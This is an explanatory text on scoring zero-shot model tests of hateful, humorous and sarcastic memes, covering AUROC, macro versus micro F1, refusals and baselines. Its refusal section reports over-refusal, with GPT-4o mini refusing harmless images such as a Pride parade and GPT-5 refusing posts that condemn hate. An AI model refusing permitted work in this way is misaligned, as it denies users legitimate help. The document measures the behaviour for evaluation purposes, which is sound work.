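The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful meme scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In the imaginary test of ten memes, the model might give the three hateful memes scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40, the skunk meme 0.70, and the other six harmless memes 0.60, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The hateful meme scores higher in 19 of the 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of a hateful and a harmless meme. In the other two, the hateful meme at 0.40 scores below the skunk meme and the meme at 0.60. AUROC is therefore 19/21, or about 0.90. Accuracy depends on the threshold and is 70% at 0.5, 80% at 0.35 and 90% at 0.75.

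The organisers of the Hateful Memes Challenge, a 2020 competition built on the dataset, chose AUROC to measure performance, as Velioglu and Rose (2020) report in *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches*. A model's AUROC can be much higher than its accuracy. In *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B without examples on HarMeme, a collection of memes about COVID-19. Its AUROC was 71.4%, but its accuracy was only 48.6%. Always answering "harmless" would have been 65% accurate. The model was moderately good at ranking harmful memes above harmless ones, but its cutoff between the two was in the wrong place. A tester could move the cutoff, but finding the right place takes labelled memes, so the test would no longer be strictly zero-shot.

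Mei and colleagues could not calculate an AUROC for GPT-4o because they had no access to its probabilities. Van and Wu instead asked the model to write down the probability that the meme was hateful. On the main test set, GPT-4o's AUROC was 74.2%, slightly below its accuracy of 75.5%. Because the classes were nearly equal in size, the labels alone, treated as scores of 0 and 1, would give an AUROC about equal to the accuracy. The written probabilities therefore ranked the memes no better than the labels would have.

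### When there is no answer

Some memes get no label because the model refuses, the model provider's software blocks the request before the model replies, or the reply contains no recognisable label. Refusals are the most troublesome for measurement because they are more common for some memes than for others.

GPT-4o mini refused 144 (30%) of the 487 memes that Selvanayagam and Kurti's program could process. They sent each refused image again with a neutral request to analyse it and without the separate caption text. The model refused 72 again, and they attributed these refusals to the image. It accepted the other 72, whose original refusals they attributed to the text.

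The even split is less reliable than it looks. Pictures in Hateful Memes have the caption printed on them, and the study describes no step to remove it, so the words may have caused some of the "image" refusals. The second request also dropped the instruction to look for hate. If the model then accepted a picture, it might have refused the first request because of that instruction, or because of the picture and caption together.

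The model clearly refused some harmless material. Selvanayagam and Kurti report that the pictures it refused when shown alone included a stock photograph of a man in a suit, a popular picture of Leonardo DiCaprio, a Pride parade and a photograph of Ethiopian Jews. It also refused a meme about the "evolution" of Indians after independence, although the meme's gold label is "not hateful".

They do not say how many of the 144 refused memes were harmless, but their other figures give a minimum. Their rule was to record every refusal as "hateful". They describe their table of results as excluding refusals, but its entries add up to 487, so it probably includes them. If so, 144 of the 217 memes recorded as hateful were refusals and only 73 were actual answers. Of the 217, 104 were harmless. At most 73 of those could have received actual answers, so at least 31 were refusals.

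Newer models can refuse nearly as often. In Sun and colleagues' six-option test, GPT-5 refused 261 of the 1,178 posts, or 22%, while none of the other eight models refused more than 1%. It refused 33% of the hateful posts and 15% of the harmless ones. Of the 109 harmless posts it refused, 90 contained text that would be hateful on its own but was not in context, for example because the post condemned it.

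A tester can treat a missing answer in three ways:

| Treatment | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Count it as wrong | Always answering, even with a guess |
| Drop the meme from the test | Refusing the difficult memes |
| Assign a default label | Refusing memes that mostly belong to the default class |

Counting a refusal as wrong suits a test of how useful a model would be in practice, but it mixes unwillingness with inability. Dropping the refused memes separates the two, but it means testing each model on a different set. Sun and colleagues dropped refusals, and GPT-5 scored 80.5%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered every post and scored 78.6%. If refusals were counted as wrong, GPT-5's score would fall to about 63%.

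In a more extreme case, from Chen and colleagues' results, Qwen2-VL-7B gave a definite label to only 38.8% of the tweets when "neutral" was available, and nearly all of those labels were "sarcastic". Its accuracy on those tweets was 71.4%, slightly higher than without the neutral option, but it labelled only 28% of all the tweets correctly.

Counting refusals as "hateful" matches a platform that hides every meme its software refuses to judge. It also gives a model that refuses every meme the same scores as one that labels every meme hateful.

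Formatting errors are easier to handle because the tester can prompt the model again, as Sun and colleagues did. This gives the model extra attempts, but it avoids counting a misplaced bracket as a failure to understand a meme.

Published results do not always show that answers are missing. Chowdhury and colleagues tested Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, on 250 hateful and 250 harmless memes. Its zero-shot recall of 0.37 on the hateful class means it found about 92 hateful memes, and its precision of 0.59 means it used the label "hateful" about 157 times. The same calculation for the other class gives about 206 uses of "non-hateful", for a total of roughly 360 labels on 500 memes. The other 140 or so memes probably had no usable answer, which lowers the model's recall but does not affect its precision.

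## Why accuracy and macro scores disagree

Accuracy weights every meme equally, whereas a macro score averages over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Results tables sometimes show a macro score higher than the same model's accuracy. This cannot happen with the usual macro-F1 on a yes-or-no task where the model always answers, so the table must involve a different formula, more classes or labels, or memes without an answer.

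### Five formulas

Suppose a test has $N$ memes and $K$ classes. For class $k$, let $g_k$ be the number of memes with that gold label, $m_k$ the number of times the model uses the label, and $c_k$ the number of times it does so correctly. Precision is $c_k/m_k$, recall is $c_k/g_k$, and their harmonic mean simplifies to $F1_k = 2c_k/(g_k+m_k)$. The usual summary scores are:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k c_k \qquad \text{macro recall} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{c_k}{g_k}$$

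$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{2c_k}{g_k+m_k} \qquad \text{weighted F1} = \sum_k \frac{g_k}{N}\cdot\frac{2c_k}{g_k+m_k}$$

$$\text{micro-F1} = \frac{2\sum_k c_k}{\sum_k g_k+\sum_k m_k}$$

Micro-F1 equals accuracy if every meme has one gold label and gets one answer, because the gold labels and the answers then each add up to $N$, the number of memes. According to scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, the manual for a Python library that computes these scores, this holds only if the calculation includes every class. Some testers leave out a common class such as "not hateful", and their micro-F1 then differs from accuracy.

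Macro recall, also called balanced accuracy, is the accuracy the model would have if all classes were equally common, as Opitz shows in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024).

Imagine a test of 1,000 memes, of which 900 are funny and 100 are not:

| Gold label | Model answers "funny" | Model answers "not funny" |
|---|---|---|
| Funny (900) | 450 | 450 |
| Not funny (100) | 10 | 90 |

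The scores are as follows, next to those of a program that always answers "funny":

| Score | Model | Always "funny" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and micro-F1 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Macro recall | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

The model is far less accurate than the program but, unlike the program, can tell the classes apart to some extent. Only macro recall reflects this. Macro-F1 is almost identical for the two because the model wrongly labels 450 funny memes "not funny", which lowers its precision on that class to 90/540, or 0.17.

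Opitz points out that macro recall also has the advantage of a fixed baseline. Any program that ignores the memes has an expected macro recall of $1/K$ for $K$ classes, whether it guesses at random or always gives the same answer. Macro-F1 has no fixed baseline. In this test, macro-F1 is 0.47 for always answering "funny", 0.09 for always answering "not funny", and about 0.50 for answering "funny" at random 90% of the time.

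### The limit on a yes-or-no task

Take two classes and a model that answers every time. Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of correct answers in the two classes, and $e$ the total number of errors. Each error counts against both classes, since it is a miss for one and a false alarm for the other. For the first class, $g+m$ is therefore $2a+e$, and for the second it is $2b+e$, which gives

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2a}{2a+e}+\frac{2b}{2b+e}\right) = \frac{a}{2a+e}+\frac{b}{2b+e}$$

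Both class scores come from one function, $f(x) = 2x/(2x+e) = 1 - e/(2x+e)$. With $e$ fixed, this function is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly as $x$ grows. The average of a concave function at two points is never greater than its value at their midpoint, so

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{f(a)+f(b)}{2} \;\le\; f\!\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right) = \frac{a+b}{a+b+e} = \text{accuracy}$$

Subtracting one side from the other gives the exact gap:

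$$\text{accuracy}-\text{macro-F1} = \frac{e\,(a-b)^2}{(a+b+e)(2a+e)(2b+e)}$$

The gap is zero if the model makes no errors or gets the same number right in both classes. Otherwise macro-F1 is lower than accuracy. In the ten-meme test from the first section, $a=5$, $b=2$ and $e=3$, so the gap is 27/910, or 0.03, which matches the accuracy of 0.70 and macro-F1 of 0.67. In the test of funny memes, the gap is 0.07.

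### Other scores with similar names

A table headed "macro" may report macro recall. That choice alone produces a gap in the example, where macro recall is 0.70 and accuracy is 0.54. A column headed "F1" may report weighted F1, which is 0.62 in the example. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy, and shows that an extra error can sometimes raise weighted F1.

Macro-F1 also has two formulas. Some researchers average the precision of all classes, average the recall of all classes, and take the harmonic mean of the two averages:

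$$\text{macro-F1}' = \frac{2 \times \text{macro precision} \times \text{macro recall}}{\text{macro precision}+\text{macro recall}}$$

In the example, precision is 0.98 (450/460) for "funny" and 0.17 for "not funny", so macro precision is 0.57. With a macro recall of 0.70, the second formula gives 0.63, compared with 0.47 from the first.

*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) shows that the two formulas rarely agree and can differ by as much as 0.5. The second formula favours models whose errors run mostly in one direction, as in the example, where 450 errors go one way and 10 the other. If the 460 errors were split evenly, both formulas would give 0.47.

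A gap of nearly 0.5 requires an extreme case. Suppose 999 of 1,000 memes are funny, and a model labels one of the funny memes "funny" and all the rest "not funny". It gets two memes right, so its accuracy is 0.002, and the mean of its two F1 scores is also 0.002. But its precision on "funny" and its recall on "not funny" are both perfect, so macro precision and macro recall are both 0.50, and so is macro-F1 by the second formula.

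Readers often cannot tell which formula a paper used. Opitz checked 42 papers describing classification contests at SemEval, the series of competitions that produced Memotion and MAMI, and found that only 24% gave a formula for their score. Macro-F1 was the most common choice, and some contests seem to have used the second version. One team reported training its system without knowing that the organisers calculated macro-F1 this way.

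### More than two classes, or more than one label

The proof relies on every error counting against every class. With three classes, an error counts against only two of them, and the third keeps its score. Suppose a test has 900 mildly funny memes, 50 very funny ones and 50 unfunny ones. A model finds all the memes in both small classes, but calls 450 of the mildly funny memes "very funny":

| Class | Memes | Correct | Times the model uses the label | F1 |
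|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly funny | 900 | 450 | 450 | 0.67 |
| Very funny | 50 | 50 | 500 | 0.18 |
| Unfunny | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |

Accuracy is 0.55 and macro-F1 is 0.62. The 50 unfunny memes make up 5% of the test, but their class has a third of the weight in the macro score. Because its F1 is 1.00, it contributes more than half of that score. *Micro and Macro Averaging*, a guide for the Python library sklearn-evaluation, warns that a macro average above the micro average can mislead, because the model may have misclassified many examples.

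The effect also occurs in real results, though it can be very small. Opitz recalculated the scores from a 2017 SemEval contest in which systems labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. One of the two joint winners had an accuracy of 65.1% and a macro-F1 of 65.4%.

A much larger difference can arise when each meme has several labels and accuracy means exact-match accuracy, the share of memes for which every label is right at once. Suppose a model answers four yes-or-no questions about each meme (funny, sarcastic, offensive, hateful) and gets each right 80% of the time. If its errors on the four questions are independent, all four answers are right for

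$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

or 41% of the memes. If each question also has equally many "yes" and "no" memes and the errors fall equally on both, its macro-F1 is 0.80. The same performance thus appears as 41% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.80.

Errors on the same meme are seldom independent, because a model that misreads the caption may get all four answers wrong. For a model that is 80% accurate on each label, exact-match accuracy would be 80% if all the errors fell on the same memes and 20% if no meme had more than one error. Exact-match accuracy therefore depends heavily on how errors cluster, which per-label scores do not measure.

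A tester can report exact-match accuracy without intending to, because scikit-learn's accuracy function returns the share of correct answers when each meme has one label but switches to exact match when each has several. The library also offers Hamming loss, the share of individual labels that are wrong, which is 0.20 in this example no matter how the errors are spread across memes.

When memes can have several labels, micro-F1 is not the same as accuracy and depends mostly on the common labels. In Kmainasi and colleagues' test of finer labels, Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) had the highest micro-F1 of any model (0.49) but a macro-F1 of 0.27, because it overused the labels "humor" and "sarcasm".

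### Memes without an answer

The proof also fails when a model leaves memes unanswered, because an unanswered meme is a miss for its own class but not a false alarm for the other. For example, suppose a model is given 50 hateful and 50 harmless memes, gives no usable answer to 15 of each, and labels the other 70 correctly. Accuracy is 0.70 if the missing answers count as wrong. In each class, the model uses the label 35 times, always correctly, and there are 50 gold labels. The F1 for each class is therefore 2 × 35 / (50 + 35), so macro-F1 is 0.82.

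That is only one of several possible scores for the same replies:

| Treatment of the 30 missing answers | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as missed, but not as a false alarm | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Assign each one the wrong label | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Record "no answer" as a third label | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Drop the memes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A tester can easily produce the 0.55 by accident. By default, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.precision_recall_fscore_support* averages over every label that appears in either the gold labels or the predictions. If the tester records an unreadable reply as "none", this adds a third class with an F1 of zero and lowers macro-F1 by a third. To prevent this, the tester has to specify which labels to include.

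Researchers disagree about how best to score refusals and unreadable replies. *JMed48k* (2026), a test based on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts them as wrong so that every model is scored on the same number of questions. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, leaves them out but reports how counting them as wrong would change the scores. Claude Fable 5 would fall from 82.2% to 81.0%.

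Whether to drop unreadable replies matters more for models that often ignore the requested format. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a study of document classification, found that across 38,377 documents, gpt-oss-20b gave 9 unreadable replies and Mistral 7B gave 2,771. Dropping the affected documents raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points. For meme tests, where refusals can exceed 20%, it is safest to report the score both with and without the affected items.

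### F1 for "yes" alone

Many tables report F1 for the positive class alone rather than an average over both classes. This is the default for scikit-learn's F1 function on yes-or-no tasks, where the positive class is the one the tester is looking for, such as "sarcastic" or "hateful". The positive-class score is often higher than accuracy, and a model can raise it by answering "yes" more often.

Suppose a share $p$ of the memes is positive, and a program answers "yes" at random with probability $q$. Its expected precision is $p$ and its expected recall is $q$, so its F1 is approximately

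$$\frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

This grows with $q$ and is greatest at $q=1$, where the program always answers "yes" and scores exactly

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that answering "yes" to everything is the best strategy for maximizing F1 when a classifier has no information. They also show that a classifier with accurate probabilities should set its threshold at half the best F1 it can reach. If its best F1 is 0.60, the classifier should say "yes" to any meme with a probability above 0.30, even though most memes with probabilities between 0.30 and 0.50 are negative.

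The always-yes scores on the main datasets are surprisingly high:

| Question | Share of "yes" | F1 for "yes" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic? (Memotion) | 79% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Humorous? (Memotion) | 76% | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Offensive? (Memotion) | 64% | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Hateful? (Hateful Memes test set) | 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Sarcastic? (MMSD2.0 test set) | 43% | 0.60 | 0.30 |

*M-ArtAgent* (2026), a study of artistic influence, reports the same 66.7% and 33.3% for always answering "yes" on its balanced test, and treats these scores as a lower bound that any useful method must beat.

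Wu and Zhuang (2026), in *Focus on What You Need*, introduce a trained sarcasm detector called GLDA and list zero-shot results for comparison. On MMSD2.0, LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) has an accuracy of 47.9% and an F1 of 56.5%. Its precision is 44.2% and its recall is 78.6%, which is enough to reconstruct its answers approximately:

| Gold label | Model answers "sarcastic" | Model answers "not sarcastic" |
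|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic (1,037) | 816 | 221 |
| Not sarcastic (1,372) | 1,032 | 340 |

The model labelled about 77% of the tweets sarcastic. Its F1 was below the 60.2% that always answering "sarcastic" would have given, and its accuracy was below the 57.0% from always answering "not sarcastic". Its F1 on the "not sarcastic" class was only about 0.35, so its macro-F1 was about 0.46, slightly below its accuracy, as the proof implies. Its macro recall was about 0.52, barely above chance.

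A model whose F1 is higher than its accuracy may still have learned something. On the older MMSD test set, Wu and Zhuang list GPT-4V (2023) with an accuracy of 71.0% and an F1 of 73.6%. It found 96.5% of the sarcastic tweets at a precision of 59.4%, so it also answered "sarcastic" too readily. But it scored well above the F1 of 56.9% from always answering "sarcastic" and the accuracy of 60.2% from always answering "not sarcastic".

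### High accuracy with a missed minority

Accuracy can also be the flattering number. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) gives the standard example of a test with 95% negative and 5% positive cases, in which a program that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate and finds nothing. Suppose the 5% are hateful memes. A model that finds four out of five of them but wrongly flags 10 of the 95 harmless ones has a lower accuracy and a higher macro score:

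| | Always "harmless" | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Macro recall | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Hateful memes found | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Real models get results close to those in the first column. On Kmainasi and colleagues' Arabic memes, Gemini 3.5 Flash was 69.4% accurate but found only 10% of the hateful memes. Always answering "not hateful" would have been 66.3% accurate.

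On a balanced test set such as Hateful Memes, accuracy and macro recall are the same, so this problem cannot arise. But hateful memes are probably much rarer on most platforms than in that dataset, which affects some scores more than others. Suppose a model has a recall of 75% on both classes, and keeps it when the share of hateful memes changes:

| Share of hateful memes | Accuracy | Macro recall | Precision on "hateful" | Macro-F1 |
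|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

On the second set, six out of seven memes the model flags are harmless. Opitz therefore recommends publishing recall for each class, so that readers can estimate precision for any other mix of classes. The estimate assumes that the memes within each class are similar in both datasets. That is doubtful for Hateful Memes, where Kiela and colleagues deliberately made many harmless memes resemble hateful ones.

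Macro scores weight every class equally, which is not always right either. The scikit-learn manual cautions that classes are often not equally important, in which case a macro score overweights rare classes. If someone is sorting memes by how funny they are, a mistake on a rare grade may matter no more than any other mistake. But a moderator who must catch hateful memes may need to give the rare class even more than equal weight.

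### Near misses on graded labels

Graded tasks also lower scores, because accuracy and macro-F1 ignore the order of the grades. *Generating health variables for a synthetic population of Santa Catarina, Brazil* (2026) gives the example of self-rated health, where predicting "very good" for someone in very poor health is penalised no more than predicting "poor".

Ordinal measures give a larger penalty to larger errors. The simplest is the mean absolute error, the average number of grades between the model's answer and the gold label. Another is within-one accuracy, the share of answers that are at most one grade off. Weighted kappa corrects for chance as well:

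$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of memes with gold grade $i$ and predicted grade $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty. The penalty is proportional to $|i-j|$ in the linear version and to $(i-j)^2$ in the quadratic version. *MetaPersona* (2026) uses the quadratic version alongside the two simpler measures to score predicted survey answers.

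In a hypothetical test of 100 memes, 25 in each of four grades, models A and B both get 10 memes right in each grade. Model A's errors swap neighbouring grades, the first with the second and the third with the fourth. Model B's errors are two grades off, swapping the first with the third and the second with the fourth.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
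| Mean absolute error | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Within-one accuracy | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.76 | 0.04 |

Model A predicts how funny the memes are fairly well and model B barely at all, but accuracy and macro-F1 do not show this difference.

Ordinal measures also have weaknesses. Amigó and Mizzaro (2020), in *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification*, object that mean absolute error assumes known distances between grades. On Memotion's offence scale, it treats the step between the two lowest grades as equal to the step between the two highest, without evidence that they are equal. They propose the Closeness Evaluation Measure, which uses the order of the grades without assuming distances. No ordinal measure can help if the labels are not really in order, which may be true of Memotion's "twisted meaning" grade for sarcasm.

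Unequal class sizes distort ordinal measures too. In Sakib and colleagues' Bangla collection, 7.3% of the memes are not funny, 81.3% are funny and 11.4% are very funny. Because the most common grade is also the middle one, a program that always answers "funny" is never more than one grade off. Its within-one accuracy is 100%, and its mean absolute error is only 0.19. *Application of predictive machine learning in pen & paper RPG game design* (2025) describes how to correct this by calculating the error for each class separately and then averaging the results. This raises the program's error to 0.67. The program's weighted kappa is zero, as it should be when the answer doesn't depend on the meme.

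Even weighted kappa changes with the class shares, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes for the quadratic version. If 85% of the memes had the lowest grade and 5% had each of the others, model A's quadratic kappa would fall from 0.76 to 0.58 with the same error rate in each grade. The linear version penalises large errors less heavily, and *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability* (2025) prefers it, citing earlier comparisons in which it was more robust.

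### What a table of results needs

A confusion matrix, which counts each combination of gold label and predicted label, would settle most of these questions. A reader can calculate every score above from it except exact-match accuracy, which needs the labels for each meme. The matrix for a yes-or-no task has only four cells, so papers have room to include it.

Inconsistencies in reported scores are hard to resolve without a confusion matrix. Wu and Zhuang's table reports a zero-shot result on MMSD2.0 for Llama 3.1 8B (2024), a text-only model. If its precision of 56.2% and recall of 57.5% refer to the sarcastic class, they imply an accuracy of about 62%, but the table gives 58.5%. Missing answers for about 93 of the non-sarcastic tweets, a different formula or a typing error would each explain the difference.

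The confusion matrix should have an extra column that counts the missing answers for each gold label, so that each row adds up to the class size. The paper should also state each class's share of the data and report the scores of a baseline that always predicts the most common class. Where F1 covers only the positive class, it should also report the scores of a baseline that always answers "yes".

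Reporting more than one summary score is useful because systems can rank differently depending on the score. Opitz suggests accuracy together with macro recall. In the 2017 tweet contest, the organisers ranked systems by macro recall, and both winners scored 68.1%. The fifth-placed system had the highest accuracy of the top eight, at 66.4%. It correctly labelled between 64% and 70% of the tweets in each class, while one of the winners correctly labelled 88% of one class and 51% of another.

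Finally, each score needs a confidence interval, because a test uses only a sample of possible memes. For an accuracy of 75% on 1,000 memes, the 95% interval is about 2.7 points either way, so a one-point lead over another model is weak evidence that the first model is better. Scores on rare classes are much less certain. The Bangla test split has 450 memes, of which about 15 should have the "hateful" grade. If a model finds nine of those 15, its recall is 60%, but the 95% Wilson interval, which works with small samples, runs from 36% to 80%. That class has the same weight as the others in a macro score, so its uncertainty makes the macro score less certain too.

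Macro-F1 and kappa have no simple formula for a confidence interval, so a tester can use the bootstrap instead. The tester draws memes at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original, then recalculates the score. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) did this for a kappa of 0.67 based on 34 items and got an interval of 0.44 to 0.86. This interval covers only the uncertainty from which items happen to be in the test set, not uncertainty about the gold labels.

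## Results on humour, sarcasm and offence

In most published zero-shot tests of humour, sarcasm and offence, the models score about as well as a program that never looks at the memes. This is hard to see from the raw scores, because such a program can score anywhere from under 20% to over 90%, depending on the task. A few models do clearly better, mainly on sarcasm.

### Four open models from 2023 and 2024

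Gavit and colleagues gave the Memotion and MAMI memes to four open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters: InstructBLIP (2023), LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision (all 2024). They prompted the models zero-shot, listing the permitted labels and asking for a classification with a brief explanation. Besides humour, sarcasm and offence, Memotion has labels for sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and for whether a meme is motivational.

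The team scored the answers with weighted F1. They do not compare the scores with simple guessing, but the class counts in their paper make that possible. If the commonest label has a share $p$ of the memes, always choosing it gives a weighted F1 of

$$\frac{2p^2}{1+p}$$

and picking one of $K$ labels at random gives approximately

$$\sum_k \frac{2p_k^2}{1+Kp_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of label $k$. These are the results, on a scale of 0 to 100:

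| Task | Labels | Range of the four models | Always the commonest label | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 4 | 23–27 | 18 | 26 |
| Sarcasm | 4 | 14–19 | 34 | 28 |
| Offence | 4 | 12–21 | 22 | 28 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 11–35 | 44 | 37 |
| Motivation | 2 | 18–52 | 51 | 51 |
| Misogyny (MAMI) | 2 | 45–57 | 33 | 50 |

On humour, the models did about as well as random guessing. On sarcasm, all four scored far below both random guessing and always choosing the most common label. The class counts cover 6,992 of Memotion's 9,871 memes, and the test memes may have had slightly different class shares. With the shares for the full collection, always choosing the most common label would score 17 on humour, 31 on sarcasm and 20 on offence. That would put Llama 3.2 slightly above this baseline on offence but would not change the result for sarcasm.

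A model can score below random guessing if it strongly prefers the wrong grade. Annotators called only 22% of the memes "not sarcastic", so a model that always gave this answer would score 8. A model that gave it most of the time would score between 8 and 28, as all four models do. Their scores may therefore depend more on which grade they favour than on how well they detect sarcasm.

Gavit and colleagues suggest that misogyny looks like the easiest task because misogynous memes contain more explicit cues, but the task has only two, equally common labels, so random guessing would score 50. LLaVA-1.6 scored 57 and Llama 3.2 scored 52, while the other two models scored below 50. The four models scored between 11 and 15 when asked which types of misogyny a meme contained.

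### Eight models from 2025 on Bangla memes

Sakib and colleagues published a test of newer models in September 2026. They used eight models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to label their Bangla memes. One prompt asked for all the labels and a one-sentence explanation in Bangla. An appendix gives the accuracy of always choosing the commonest label, which appears here in the last row:

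| Model | Humour | Sarcasm | Offence | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.1% | 41.7% | 43.2% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.9% | 68.5% | 66.1% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.6% | 35.3% | 57.0% | 35.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.7% | 38.9% | 43.2% | 27.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.4% | 42.8% | 61.8% | 29.5% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 80.3% | 38.1% | 58.2% | 39.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.2% | 27.9% | 50.4% | 41.1% |
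| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4% | 30.2% | 52.5% | 34.4% |
| Always the commonest label | 81.3% | 49.6% | 65.2% | 62.7% |

No model beat the baseline on humour or sentiment. Only Claude beat it on sarcasm and offence, and its lead on offence is too small to mean much. The accuracy of about 80% on humour comes from the make-up of the dataset, so it is not evidence of better performance than the 23–27 on Memotion.

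The same is true of motivation, the fifth task. Sakib and colleagues call it the easiest, probably because motivational memes have direct cues. Seven of the eight models scored between 93.3% and 95.1%. But 94.4% of the memes are "not motivational", so a model could score 94.4% without recognising a single motivational meme.

The models look somewhat better on F1. The appendix gives a weighted F1 for the baseline, and the models' F1 scores appear to be weighted too:

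| Task | Baseline F1 | Highest model F1 | Models above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 72.9 | 78.4 (Claude) | 6 of 8 |
| Sarcasm | 32.9 | 67.9 (Claude) | 5 of 8 |
| Offence | 51.5 | 63.4 (Claude) | 6 of 8 |
| Sentiment | 48.4 | 53.8 (Claude) | 1 of 8 |

A model can raise its F1 by finding a few of the less common memes, even if it mislabels some common ones. Several models seem to have done this. But only Claude's average over all five tasks was above the baseline, at 71.4 against 59.5. GPT-5.2 came next with 59.1.

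Claude's 68.5% on sarcasm is almost 26 points above the next model, and another figure in the paper is a reason for caution. When Claude had to reason step by step first, its sarcasm accuracy was 42.9% but its F1 was 65.5. Precision cannot exceed 1, so the F1 of a class with recall $r$ is at most $2r/(1+r)$. It follows that if accuracy is $a$, then

$$\text{weighted F1} \le \frac{2a}{1+a}$$

which is 60.0 for an accuracy of 42.9%. If the F1 is weighted, the two figures cannot describe the same set of answers, so at least one is probably a mistake. Claude's zero-shot accuracy and F1 are consistent with each other, but an independent test would be useful before anyone relies on this lead.

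The explanations are better evidence of what the models understood. Sakib and colleagues had a language model check whether each explanation matched the core meaning of one written by a person. Three people also graded the explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one, and the team converted the average to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Humour accuracy | Explanations with the right core meaning | Human grade |
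|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.9% | 53.0% | 81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.1% | 34.7% | 69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.6% | 33.6% | 74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.2% | 17.0% | 36 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.4% | 2.9% | 14 |

Gemma had nearly the same humour accuracy as GPT-5.2 but explained almost none of the memes correctly. Humour accuracy therefore did not reveal that GPT-5.2 understood many of the jokes and Gemma hardly any.

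Some of the models' errors may have come from misreading the captions. When the models transcribed them, even GPT-5.2 scored only 44 out of 100 on word overlap with a human transcription, and Phi-4 scored 27. Llama 4 Maverick's F1 on sarcasm was 22.0 with the whole meme and 42.2 with the text alone, which would be consistent with it understanding written Bangla better than it reads stylised Bangla lettering in a picture. The test is therefore weaker evidence of how these models handle humour in languages they read well.

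### Models that give one answer to everything

Some models may not be distinguishing between memes at all. *CMBAN*, by Alam, Mazumder and colleagues (2025), contains 2,641 Bangla cartoon memes, many with some English in the caption. The team asked 12 models the same five questions and concluded that the two commercial models, GPT-4o mini (2024) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025), did better than the ten open ones. Some of the accuracies are suspiciously alike:

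| Model | Humour | Sarcasm | Offence | Motivation | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023), zero-shot | 41.75% | 31.58% | 75.44% | 46.67% | 23.51% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (2024), zero-shot | 41.75% | 31.58% | 75.44% | 46.67% | 23.51% |
| Llama 3.2 (2024), reasoning first | 41.75% | 40.35% | 75.44% | 53.33% | 43.86% |
| Llama 3.2 (2024), after fine-tuning | 41.75% | 40.35% | 75.44% | 53.33% | 43.86% |
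| Gemini 2.0 Flash, zero-shot | 43.51% | 40.00% | 72.29% | 54.39% | 35.44% |
| GPT-4o mini, zero-shot | 44.50% | 42.78% | 75.50% | 55.32% | 37.50% |

Five of the ten open models had a zero-shot accuracy of exactly 41.75% on humour. The simplest explanation is that they gave every meme the same label, which was correct for 41.75% of the memes. Some models also seem to have done this on motivation, a yes-or-no question. The accuracies of 46.67% and 53.33% on that task add up to 100%, as they would if some models always answered "yes" and others always "no".

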